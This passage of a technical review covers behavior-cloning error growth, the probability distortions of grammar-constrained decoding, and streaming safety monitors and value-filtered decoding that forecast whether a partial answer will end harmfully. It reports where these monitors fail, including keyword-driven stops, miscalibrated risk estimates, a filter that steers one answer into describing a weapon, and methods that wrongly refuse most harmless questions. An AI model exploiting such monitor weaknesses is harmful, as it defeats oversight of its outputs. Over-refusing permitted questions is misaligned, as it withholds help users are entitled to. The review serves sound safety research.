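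These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking figure had continuous actions too, but its imitators did not get worse as runs got longer. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behavior cloning keeps errors under control if the expert's runs cover the neighbouring states widely enough.

### Acting in blocks and adding noise

Robot developers were already using two techniques that limit this error growth. In action chunking, the policy looks at the state once, predicts several actions and carries them out without looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this removes the exponential growth when the system is stable on its own. In the two-system example, feedback between an imperfect policy and the system caused this growth. There is no feedback within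 a chunk, so deviations fade at the system's own rate.

The block has to be long enough for the system to shrink a deviation by more than the policy's next reaction can magnify it. Suppose one reaction can magnify a deviation fivefold, and the system shrinks deviations by 20% per step. The block then needs eight steps, since $5\times0.8^7=1.05$ but $5\times0.8^8=0.84$. Because deviations shrink exponentially, the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the magnification. With such blocks, the squared error of a whole run is at most a constant times the training error, however long the run. The theorem also requires the learned policy to be stable on some model of the system, though the model need not be accurate. Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to ensure this.

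In a test on a simulated robot arm that had to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it, success rose sharply when the policy carried out slightly longer blocks of actions. Predicting many actions but carrying out only the first did not have this effect, so the benefit came from not reacting to new observations within a block, not just from better training. The method suited the arm because the policy chose target positions and a fast low-level controller steered towards them, which made the system controlled by the policy stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

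For systems that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. During some demonstrations, they add random noise to the expert's actions before the robot carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The robot strays from its usual path, and the recording shows how the expert brings it back. In the two-system example, a small push that made $x$ nonzero would show whether the expert responds with $-1.5x$ or $+0.875x$.

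The noise need not cover every possible state. It enters the system through the robot's actions, as the learner's errors do, so it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors would grow fastest. If half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, and the policies and dynamics are smooth enough, the squared error of a run is at most proportional to the run's length times the training error. The clean half matters because noise shifts the robot's average path, and a learner that saw only noisy runs could keep an error on the normal path that more data would not remove.

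In HalfCheetah, adding enough noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations brought behavior cloning to about the level of DAgger, an older method in which the expert repeatedly provides the correct actions for states the learner reaches. The noisy demonstrations needed only one round of data collection. More noise worked better up to a point, although earlier theory recommended very little. Recording the noisy actions as if the expert had intended them ruined the result. This much noise is not always practical, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of robots that do delicate manual work.

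### Text and robots compared

In both fields, training improves single steps in the expert's states. For text, the step losses add up exactly to the loss for the whole sequence, so a guarantee for the whole sequence follows if the model class is good enough. For a robot with continuous actions, one can conclude little from a small training loss without knowing whether the closed loop shrinks deviations. Physics may help correct the robot's errors, but a wrong token stays in the prefix, and nothing outside the model corrects the text. The counting experiments showed that whether later tokens recover depends on the model and the information it receives.

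This difference affects how well remedies transfer between text and robots. Working in blocks helps both, but for unrelated reasons. Learning blocks of tokens jointly reduces the distortion caused by the loss function, while acting in blocks temporarily stops a robot from reacting to its own errors. A text generator that ignored its last eight tokens would gain nothing comparable.

Demonstrations of recovery are also harder to obtain for text. When noise disturbs a robot, the expert responds to the state that results. But if one changes a word in a training text, the next word is still the one the author wrote for the original sentence, and it may be wrong after the altered word. Scheduled sampling, a method from 2015, mixes the model's own tokens into the prefixes during training to prepare it for its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether the mismatch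 between training and generated prefixes matters much in practice, and whether changing the training objective addresses it.

A language-model agent belongs with text in this comparison even when it sends payments or edits files, because its actions are sequences of tokens. If its model class contained the expert's policy, the horizon-free guarantee would cover its whole run, including its tools' responses. An agent that copied the expert faithfully would also copy the expert's faults, just as speculative decoding preserves the faults of its target model.

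## Grammar-constrained decoding: valid output, altered probabilities

A language model will occasionally leave a bracket open or misspell a field name, which can cause programs that read the output to fail. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents these errors by checking each token against a formal grammar as the model writes. It needs no retraining, and developers use it widely for database queries, code and JSON. The method guarantees the format of a finished text, but it changes the probability of each valid text, sometimes drastically.

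### How the mask works

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. Most tools accept context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets. A parser, which works out how a string fits the grammar, follows the text as it grows and determines which tokens may come next. The sampler masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

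*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines the allowed tokens precisely. If $L$ is the set of valid strings and $x$ is the prefix, then token $v$ is allowed if some continuation $z$ completes the text:

$$A(x)=\{v:\ \exists z,\ xvz\in L\}$$

The masked probability of an allowed token is

$$q(v\mid x)=\frac{p(v\mid x)}{\sum_{w\in A(x)}p(w\mid x)}$$

Suppose a JSON field must contain a number, and the model gives probability 0.5 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to the digit 4 and 0.2 to the digit 3. Masking removes the quotation mark, and renormalizing raises the probability of 4 to 0.6 and of 3 to 0.4.

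Tokens often split the words of a formal language. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes the operator "bvand" piece by piece, starting with "b" and "v". The parser advances only when the word is complete, so the decoding tool also has to track which words could still match the unfinished piece.

How a grammar is written affects speed but not the mask. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars for the same set of strings always allow the same tokens. They also give a pair of such grammars for which the parsing work per token is constant with one and grows with the square of the prefix length with the other.

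### What the guarantee covers

Every text that the model ends with its end-of-text token is valid. Alpay and Senturk prove this by induction, using the invariant that the current prefix can still be extended to a valid string. The invariant holds at the start, and every allowed token preserves it. The mask allows the end token only when the prefix is already a valid string.

The proof requires a check that determines whether a prefix can still be completed. Suppose the output must consist of exactly ten balanced brackets. A check that only detects existing errors would accept six opening brackets in a row, although the remaining four brackets cannot close them all. Parsers can perform the necessary check for context-free grammars, but rules about a program's meaning are harder to check. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a type checker for program code and had to restart generation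 whenever the checker produced no result for a token within 60 seconds.

The model must also finish before it reaches the length limit. A JSON object cut off in the middle of a field is invalid, even though the prefix could have been completed. A model can keep adding items to a list without ever violating the mask, so the mask guarantees that the prefix stays valid (a safety property) but not that the text ends (a liveness property). The grammar can include a maximum length, but the parser then has to track the remaining length as well.

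### Seventeen valid strings

A small example shows how masking changes probabilities. Suppose a model writes five bits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows only 0s after an initial 0. Seventeen strings are therefore valid: 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. Keeping only the valid strings and preserving their relative probabilities would give each a probability of 1/17.

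The mask allows either first bit, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2 instead of 1/17. The other sixteen strings have probability 1/32 each. The total variation distance between the masked and the correct distribution is $1/2-1/17$, or about 0.44.

Let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $t$ of a valid text $y$. Masking divides by $Z_t$ at every step, so the probability of the text becomes

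$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_T}$$

For 00000, the first factor is 1 and the other four are 1/2, so their product is 1/16 and the probability under masking is $(1/32)/(1/16)=1/2$. For strings starting with 1, every factor is 1, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged. Masking therefore favours texts in which the model assigned much of its probability to forbidden tokens along the way.

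This happens in ordinary programming. In an example from Li and colleagues, the user needs a function from the PyTorch library to compute the rank of a matrix. The model assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which the user's version of PyTorch no longer has. It assigns 19.21% to the replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to an unrelated function, `matrix_power`.

The mask allows the model to start with "matrix_" because `matrix_power` is a valid name. After "matrix_", the model gives 99.59% of the probability to "rank", which the mask forbids. Rescaling the remaining probabilities makes `matrix_power` the most likely result, at 57.70%, compared with 20.12% for the right function. Without the mask, the right function was 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`.

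### The correct rule

To preserve the model's relative probabilities, a decoder needs the look-ahead probability $h(x)$, here the chance that the model, continuing freely from prefix $x$, will produce a valid text. Bayes' rule again weights each token by the look-ahead probability after it, and dividing by the look-ahead probability before it makes the results sum to 1:

$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\text{valid})=p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{h(y_{\le t})}{h(y_{<t})}$$

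This rule is Doob's $h$-transform. When the step probabilities are multiplied together, every intermediate value of $h$ cancels. A valid text $y$ has $h=1$ at the end, so its probability is $p(y)/h(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prefix. The rule therefore divides the original probability of every valid text by the same number, which masking does not ensure.

In the five-bit example, $h(\varnothing)=17/32$. After a first 0, the model must produce four more zeros, so $h(0)=1/16$, while $h(1)=1$. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is

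$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1/16}{17/32}=\frac1{17}$$

For the second bit, $h(00)=1/8$, and the corrected probability of another 0 is $\frac12\cdot\frac{1/8}{1/16}=1$. The remaining zeros are certain for the same reason, so 00000 has probability 1/17. Each string starting with 1 has probability $\frac{16}{17}\cdot\frac1{16}$, which is also 1/17.

Masking uses the same value of $h$ for every allowed token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a masked step is correct exactly when the true look-ahead probabilities are all equal. They are nearly equal for a loose format in which the model rarely makes mistakes, but they can differ greatly when an early token determines how much of the model's likely continuation the grammar will forbid.

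### Why looking ahead is hard

Computing $h$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Nie and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Their proof uses a model that gives every symbol the same probability, so $h$ after the first symbol is the share of continuations that are valid. Multiplying this share by the number of continuations and summing over all first symbols gives the number of valid strings of a given length, and computing that number is #P-complete. In the five-bit example, the sum is $16\cdot\frac1{16}+16\cdot1=17$.

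A neural model creates a further difficulty. Its predictions depend on the whole prefix, so two prefixes at the same point in the grammar can have different look-ahead probabilities.

Estimates need to be accurate when valid continuations are rare. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, and $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ under the masked next-token distribution, then the corrected next-token distribution is within total variation distance

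$$\frac{\delta}{\bar h-\delta}$$

of the right one. For $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.11 if $\bar h=0.5$, but if $\bar h=0.06$ it exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

Nie and colleagues used a toy model to test several estimates on strings of balanced brackets with at most 16 characters. Masking produced a distribution at distance 0.418 from the correct one. Looking one token ahead required almost no extra computation and reduced the distance to 0.359, but on a small JSON format it raised the distance from 0.575 to 0.622. Letting the model finish the text eight times from each candidate token reduced the bracket distance to 0.018, but took about 86 model runs per position.

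### Speculative decoding under a grammar

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one, exactly reproduces the distribution of its target. Many services combine it with masking. Nie and colleagues prove that the combination reproduces the masked distribution, so it does not give the correct distribution over valid texts when the two differ. Their result covers decoders that get information about the grammar only from the allowed tokens at each step, apply the standard acceptance rule to the masked distributions, and restore the parser's state after rejecting a draft. In the five-bit example, such a decoder would write 00000 half the time, however good the draft model.

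In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the measured output was within 0.007 of the masked distribution. With Qwen3-8B, the distance from the correct distribution ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings and was 0.996 for balanced brackets.

The bracket result is extreme because Qwen3-8B, without the grammar constraint, would produce a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. The "correct" distribution describes what the model does in those rare cases, and a user might not prefer it.

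The impossibility result applies only to a single pass that treats the masked distribution as its target. Some methods that discard, compare or revise drafts reach the correct distribution using only the mask and the model's own probabilities. Speculative decoding is exact again if its acceptance rule uses the $h$-corrected distribution instead of the masked one. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on JSON formats small enough for them to list every valid string.

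### Remedies that cost more for every text

Rejection sampling, the simplest exact method, lets the model write freely and discards invalid texts. A valid text takes $1/h(\varnothing)$ attempts on average, which is fewer than two for the five bits. It takes far more when the model rarely follows the grammar. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B wrote test files for the SQLite database. Only 2 of 500 fitted the grammar, so a valid file would take about 250 attempts.

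Adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), which Kanghee Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates its estimates of $h$ from one draft to the next. It starts with $h=1$ for every prefix. Whenever the grammar forbids a continuation, ASAp subtracts that continuation's probability from the estimates for the prefixes that led to it. In the five-bit example, one draft starting with 0 lowers the estimate of $h(0)$ from 1 to 1/16, and all later drafts then have the correct probabilities.

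Realistic grammars have far more dead ends. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that ASAp performs much like rejection sampling when errors are common, because the number of wrong texts it has to find grows exponentially with length. In the SQLite test, 100 samples from ASAp were farther from the correct distribution than samples from plain masking.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which revises a valid text repeatedly. It starts with a masked text $w$, keeps a randomly chosen part of its beginning, and generates a new ending with the mask. If $r(w'\mid w)$ is the probability of proposing $w'$ from $w$, the new text replaces the old one with probability

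$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(w')\,r(w\mid w')}{p(w)\,r(w'\mid w)}\right)$$

The unknown $h(\varnothing)$ cancels out of this ratio. In the version that regenerates the entire text, a proposal to leave 00000 always succeeds, but a proposal to move to 00000 from another string succeeds one time in sixteen. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to about 7% after five steps and approaches 1/17, or 5.9%.

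Each step requires generating up to a whole text, so this method suits uses that need varied samples. One is fuzzing, which searches for bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The researchers started a fuzzer with 100 SQLite files from each method and measured what share of the program's branches it reached in an hour. It reached 28.3% with masked files, 29.9% with ASAp's, and 33.7% with files from the best Markov chain variant after ten steps. But among the three variants, the ones closer to the correct distribution reached fewer branches, so a more faithful distribution is not the only reason for the gain.

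Sequential Monte Carlo generates several texts in parallel. At every step, it multiplies each text's weight by $Z_t$, then copies texts with large weights and drops those with small ones. In the five-bit example, about half the texts start with 0. Their weights fall to 1/16, while the others stay at 1. With many texts, the share of 00000 is therefore $\frac{1/16}{1+1/16}$, or 1/17. The amount of computation grows with the number of texts.

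AdapTrack, the method of Li and colleagues, goes back to change earlier tokens when the grammar forbids much of what the model wanted to write next. After finding a forbidden token, it recalculates the probability of each earlier choice and keeps that choice with probability new/old. In the PyTorch example, the probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the decoder keeps it less than 1% of the time. For the five bits, the estimated probability of the first 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17 as the decoder discovers each forbidden 1. The chance that 0 survives every check is

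$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac35\cdot\frac59\cdot\frac9{17}=\frac1{17}$$

The test used 419 TensorFlow functions whose names are longer in version 2 than in version 1. The models could not infer the version from the code, but the checker could identify which names were valid. The table gives the share of first attempts that were correct for version 2, along with results from two other tests.

| Test and model | No constraint | Masking | Backtracking |
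|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| The same functions in real code, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| General programming tasks, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |

Backtracking required about 60% more model runs than masking for the renamed functions, and about 20% more when the old names were valid. The first test was built to expose the problem, so the smaller gain on general programming is a better guide to everyday use. Backtracking also works only if nobody has acted on the draft yet, so it can't undo an email that an agent has already sent.

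### Remedies that cost more for every grammar

A service that uses one grammar for thousands of requests can learn the correction in advance. SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, estimates $h$ from the parser's state, the unfinished word and the candidate token. It does this with a small statistical model, fitted in at most five minutes to 1,000 texts that the language model writes without a mask, each labelled valid or invalid. During generation, SHIM multiplies the masked probabilities by its estimates and rescales them, so the output is still guaranteed to fit the grammar.

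On 14 grammars for expressions about binary numbers, a simple version of SHIM reduced the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distribution and the correct one from 0.165 to 0.038, and it came closer than masking on 12 of them. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Masking was probably slower than SHIM because it more often forced the model into long texts. The evidence for database queries is weaker. This version of SHIM did better than masking on three of four queries and worse on the fourth, which combined several tables. ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one sample with the full query grammar.

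SHIM needs valid examples to learn from. If the model follows the grammar only 0.4% of the time, as in the SQLite test, 1,000 texts generated without the grammar constraint contain about four valid examples.

Another approach is to change the model itself. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari et al., 2026) trains it by reinforcement learning on its own masked outputs. For each input, the model samples three outputs, and a search for high-probability outputs adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores how likely each output is given the input, and how well one could reconstruct the input from the output. Training then makes outputs with above-average scores more likely, without needing human-written answers.

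The tests covered translating text into a written notation for sign language, classifying scientific papers, and finding names in text, with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points out of 100 compared with always choosing the most likely allowed token. Only training with both rewards improved on the untrained model in every test, though a single reward sometimes did better. On finding names, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75 before training, 79 after training with both rewards, 86 with only the reward for likely outputs, and 60 with only the reward for reconstruction.

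Tuccio and colleagues also compared the smallest trained model with sequential Monte Carlo on the untrained one, using ten parallel texts. On finding names, the two methods scored about the same (57.7 and 57.8), up from 43.4 with plain masking. On sign-language translation, training raised the score from 33.9 to 55.4, while sequential Monte Carlo lowered it to 23.6. These runs used extra task-specific checks and returned only the best text, so they do not measure how well sequential Monte Carlo reproduces the correct distribution. GrammarRL doesn't aim for that distribution and needs new training for each new grammar.

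### Valid output with the wrong content

A grammar can require a meeting's duration to be a whole number, but it can't ensure that the number is the one the user asked for. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to create calendar entries. Every entry was valid JSON with the required fields, with or without a mask, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors with the mask were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting.

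In a larger test with three models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Much of that drop arises because the 19.7% includes right answers inside malformed JSON. Counting only usable outputs, the share of correct answers fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. This is a practical problem because a program can detect a malformed output and try again, but it will accept a valid one even if the answer is wrong.

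Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, dispute that masking itself reduces accuracy. Masking divides a valid text's probability by numbers no larger than 1, so it never makes a valid text less likely. In the five-bit example, the strings starting with 1 stay at 1/32, and 00000 gains the probability of all fifteen invalid strings. With the same prompt and preceding reasoning, masking therefore cannot lower the chance of a correct answer that the grammar allows.

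Their experiments with eleven open models support this. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. It reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer. Requiring exactly four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to comparisons that changed the prompt or the output format along with the mask.

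By the same argument, ideal masking cannot explain the calendar result, because a mask that allowed every entry the validator accepted would have made correct entries at least as likely as they were without it. Either the mask excluded acceptable ways of writing an entry, such as a different order of fields, or something else differed between the two setups. Ray treats the loss as a property of the whole serving system, and one model's accuracy in the study changed when it ran on different serving software. Li and colleagues likewise attribute cases where free generation beat masking to the limits of their type checker.

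Speed varies as much between systems. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain prompting on school mathematics problems, but in tests by Özgü and colleagues, masking was slightly faster than free generation.

Results from Ray and from Nguyen and colleagues both support letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. Qwen3.5-9B scored 77% on the letter task when it had to reason inside a JSON field, and 89.9% when it reasoned freely before a constrained answer. In a smaller test of four models, Ray found 26.8% accuracy when the format had room only for the answer, and 40.7% when the models solved the problem first and software then packaged the answer.

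## Predicting from a partial output how it will end

A grammar defines exactly which texts are valid, but harmful text has no such definition, and single words are a poor guide to it. If a user asks how to kill a process in Linux, a correct answer soon contains the word "kill". *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to show how a check on single tokens can make a model refuse a harmless request. A reassuring opening can also mislead. In an example from *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues), an answer begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide.

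A better check estimates how the text is likely to end. Let $r(X,Y)$ be 1 if a judge considers the finished answer $Y$ to prompt $X$ safe, and 0 if not. The value function is the look-ahead probability of a safe ending:

$$V_t=P_\pi\big(r(X,Y)=1\mid X,\,y_{1:t}\big)$$

$\pi$ is the model that generates the rest of the output. Before each token, $V$ equals the average of its possible values after that token, weighted by each token's probability under $\pi$.

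Exact look-ahead is hard even for grammars, so developers estimate $V$. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) sample 16 continuations of each training prefix, four from each of four models. Another model scores the continuations for harm, and the monitor, StreamGuard, learns to predict the average score. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) collect 16 or 24 full answers to each of 5,000 prompts and label each answer safe or unsafe. A small network learns to predict that label from the language model's internal state at every token.

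Kavumba and colleagues object to giving every prefix the label of the complete answer, because "The" would then be labeled unsafe whenever it opens a harmful answer. This matters less when the training data contain many answers with the same opening. If nine in ten of them end safely, predicting a 0.9 probability of a safe ending gives the lowest average logarithmic loss for that opening.

### Reweighting or rejecting tokens

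A decoder can use $V$ to make tokens with safer expected endings more likely. A common rule multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V_t}$ and rescales, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Einbinder and colleagues instead mask tokens, as grammar-constrained decoding does. They reject every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The table applies both rules to three possible tokens.

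| Token | Original probability | Value | Reweighted ($\lambda=2$) | Filtered ($c=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.9 | 70% | 62.5% |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 23% | 37.5% |
| C | 20% | 0.2 | 7% | 0% |

Both rules raise the expected value from 0.67 to between 0.78 and 0.79. Reweighting also changes the balance between A and B, while filtering keeps it at 5 to 3. If all three values were above 0.5, the filter would change nothing.

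This is the aim of value-filtered decoding. Among all next-token distributions that exclude tokens below the threshold $c$, the filtered one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. In practice, the decoder draws one token from the model and keeps it if its estimated value reaches $c$. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimate.

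### What the filter guarantees

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, filtering never makes a safe ending less likely and keeps its probability at least $c$ after every permitted prefix. The proof works backwards from the end of the text, using the fact that removing tokens with values below the threshold from a set whose average is above it can only raise the average.

Exact values would give a stronger result, because every finished answer would be safe for any threshold $c$ above zero. When the answer is complete, $V$ is either 0 or 1, so the filter rejects any last token that would make the answer unsafe. If at least one first token reaches the threshold, a permitted token exists at every later step, because an average of at least $c$ needs at least one value that high. An exact grammar mask similarly ensures that every finished text is valid. Unsafe answers therefore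 come from errors in the estimates or from a failure to draw a permitted token. A higher threshold lets the filter tolerate larger errors in the estimates.

The method also limits needless interventions, meaning changes to answers that would have been safe anyway. Suppose 90% of the model's answers to a prompt are safe. The odds of an unsafe ending start at 1 to 9. Among the answers that do end safely, these odds keep the same average at every step. They are never negative, so the probability that they ever rise to 1 to 1, where $V$ is 0.5, is at most one in nine. If $p$ is the share of safe answers to a prompt, the general bound is

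$$P(V_t<c\text{ at some step}\mid\text{safe ending})\;\le\;\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

averaged over the prompts behind safe answers. The length of the answer does not appear in it, although the filter checks every token.

This bound also requires exact values, so when the values are estimated, the researchers choose the threshold from data. They record the lowest estimate in each of several hundred safe answers and set $c$ so that at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of these minimums fall below it. If new safe answers come from the same distribution, the filter will disturb at most that share of them on average. This guarantee holds for any estimator, even one that returns random numbers, so it does not limit how many unsafe answers remain.

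### Results

The tests used Mistral, Llama and Gemma models and three public sets of prompts. On HH-RLHF, one of the prompt sets, 84% of answers were harmless without the filter. The table shows the results with the filter.

| Permitted needless interventions ($\alpha$) | Answers unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
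| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At the 5% setting, the filter changed about 17% of answers without making them safer overall. Needless interventions can account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so most of the changed answers must have been unsafe originally. This suggests that the estimator found most of the unsafe answers, but replacing a token often led to another unsafe answer. At stricter settings, the filter changed most answers and harmlessness improved. Part of the fall in helpfulness is intended, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

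Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the training answers and judged the results, so the estimator may have learned some of the judge's mistakes. The researchers agreed with Llama's safety labels in 256 of 280 cases.

They also compared the filter with reweighting while adding random noise to the estimates. The filter produced more harmless answers in 14 of 15 comparisons. Without added noise, 93.5% of the filter's answers on HH-RLHF were harmless, against 90.5% for reweighting, and on another set the figures were 93.5% and 79.5%. But the reweighting used the weakest of its five settings, while the filter's settings allowed it to disturb 45% to 85% of safe answers. The researchers matched the settings by the threshold each implied, which is reasonable in their theory but favours the filter on safety.

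Some interventions did harm. When asked about an incendiary weapon, the unfiltered model declined and suggested safe, legal hobbies. With the filter, the answer began the same way but diverged after a warning and started to describe the weapon.

### Why intervening changes the value

$V$ is the probability of a safe ending if the original model writes the rest without a filter. When a filter is running, a prefix with a low $V$ may still be quite safe if the filter can remove the harmful continuations later. Rejecting that prefix early would then be unnecessary.

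An example shows how this can combine with a small error. An answer has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The threshold is 0.5. Without a filter, the answer ends safely 52% of the time after A and 48% after B. Suppose that after A the estimator correctly classifies every harmful second token, so the filter removes them all. After B, it classifies the harmful tokens as safe, so the filter keeps them.

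With the correct values for the first step, 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B, the filter always chooses A, and every answer is safe. If each estimate is off by 0.03, so that A gets 0.49 and B gets 0.51, the filter always chooses B, and only 48% of answers are safe. This is lower than the unfiltered model's rate of $0.9\times0.52+0.1\times0.48$, or 51.6%.

The same error would hardly affect reweighting with $\lambda=2$, where the probability of A falls from 90.7% to 89.6%. The comparison reverses when values are far from the threshold, because small errors then have no effect on the filter. Einbinder and colleagues' claim that filtering is more robust depends on values being far from the threshold. Their estimator's average calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed rates of safe endings, was between 0.13 and 0.20, several times the error in the example.

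A monitor built for many models can also misjudge the risk for each one. StreamGuard is trained to predict the average risk over continuations from four models. If a prefix leads one model to a harmful ending 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, an equal mixture of the two gives 21%, which is wrong for both. Kavumba and colleagues use a mixture to depend less on any single model, and they warn that a model that refuses too readily would hide the risk.

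### Monitors that stop an answer

Many deployed monitors read the answer as it appears and stop it when it looks harmful. Because they do not choose tokens, they avoid the problem of steering the text somewhere worse. Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, works this way. The researchers built a training set of 29,000 prompts and responses. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in them as harmful.

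The monitor learns from these token labels and from the label of the whole response. An additional loss penalizes it for predicting that a response is harmful when it flags none of the tokens. In use, it gives each token a harm score $s_j$ and stops the response at the first token $i$ where

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mathbf 1[s_j\ge\theta]\;\ge\;k$$

The method stops a response once $k$ tokens have exceeded the threshold $\theta$. Raising $k$ towards 10 increased precision, the share of stopped responses that were harmful, from about 84% to 98%, but lowered recall, the share of harmful responses stopped, from about 99% to 91%. Because the count never falls, a long harmless answer is more likely to be stopped by mistake.

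Training on partial text helped the monitor. Its three versions had macro F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9 out of 100, where F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over harmful and harmless responses. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier trained only on complete responses scored 92.8 on complete texts but 78.6 on partial ones.

The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first tenth. It has to read a harmless response to the end before clearing it, because harm may still appear.

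The test responses came from the same collection as the training data, and the monitor did worse on other data. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version on three other sets of responses. Its average F1 for harmful responses was 74.5, compared with 97.2 in the original test. Fang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but the drop is large. They also had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses and found that the monitor tended to stop before that point. They take this as a sign that it reacts to keywords, but good forecasting would also produce early stops.

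Forecasting has shown a modest advantage over detecting harm that is already present. Of 813 unsafe responses, StreamGuard, the forecasting model, flagged 92.6% by the end of the marked unsafe sentence and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is trained to detect when a response becomes unsafe, flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. Their false-alarm rates on harmless responses with alarming words were almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

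Developers have also tried to make monitors less sensitive to single tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) judges whole sentences because a token carries only a fragment of meaning. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) stops at one token with a very high risk score or at two consecutive tokens above a lower threshold. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that monitors refuse harmless text and miss harmful text because they cannot see future tokens.

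### Averaging risk over the sequence

Tan and colleagues' system, SEAT, smooths the risk over many steps. It writes four answers in parallel. At each step of an answer, a safety model estimates the probability $s(v)$ that each likely next token $v$ is safe. The risk at that step is the total probability of unsafe tokens:

$$U_t=\sum_v p(v)\,\big(1-s(v)\big)$$

SEAT then updates a moving average, $R_t=\rho R_{t-1}+(1-\rho)U_t$. With $\rho=0.8$ and a current average of 0.05, one step with a risk of 0.8, such as the word "kill" in the Linux answer, raises the average only to 0.20, and it falls again if the next steps are harmless. Five such steps in a row raise it to 0.55. SEAT converts this average into a safety score that also depends on how the answer compares with the other three. It refuses only if all four scores are below a threshold at the same step, and otherwise returns the answer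 with the highest final score.

The researchers call this accumulation, but a moving average gives past risks less weight over time. After ten steps, a risk has 11% of its initial weight. If every step carries a risk of 0.05, the average stays at 0.05 however long the answer becomes. SEAT is therefore suited to handling short bursts of false alarms, but it would not enforce a cumulative limit such as the calendar agent's disclosure budget.

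In tests with SEAT, Vicuna-7B, an older open model, gave unsafe answers to between 0% and 6% of adversarial prompts from four collections. It wrongly refused 3% and 9% of the questions in two sets of harmless questions designed to sound dangerous. With an earlier method, SafeDecoding, it gave unsafe answers to at most 4% of the adversarial prompts but refused 62% and 100% of the harmless questions. Llama 2 with SEAT wrongly refused 10% and 26% of the harmless questions.

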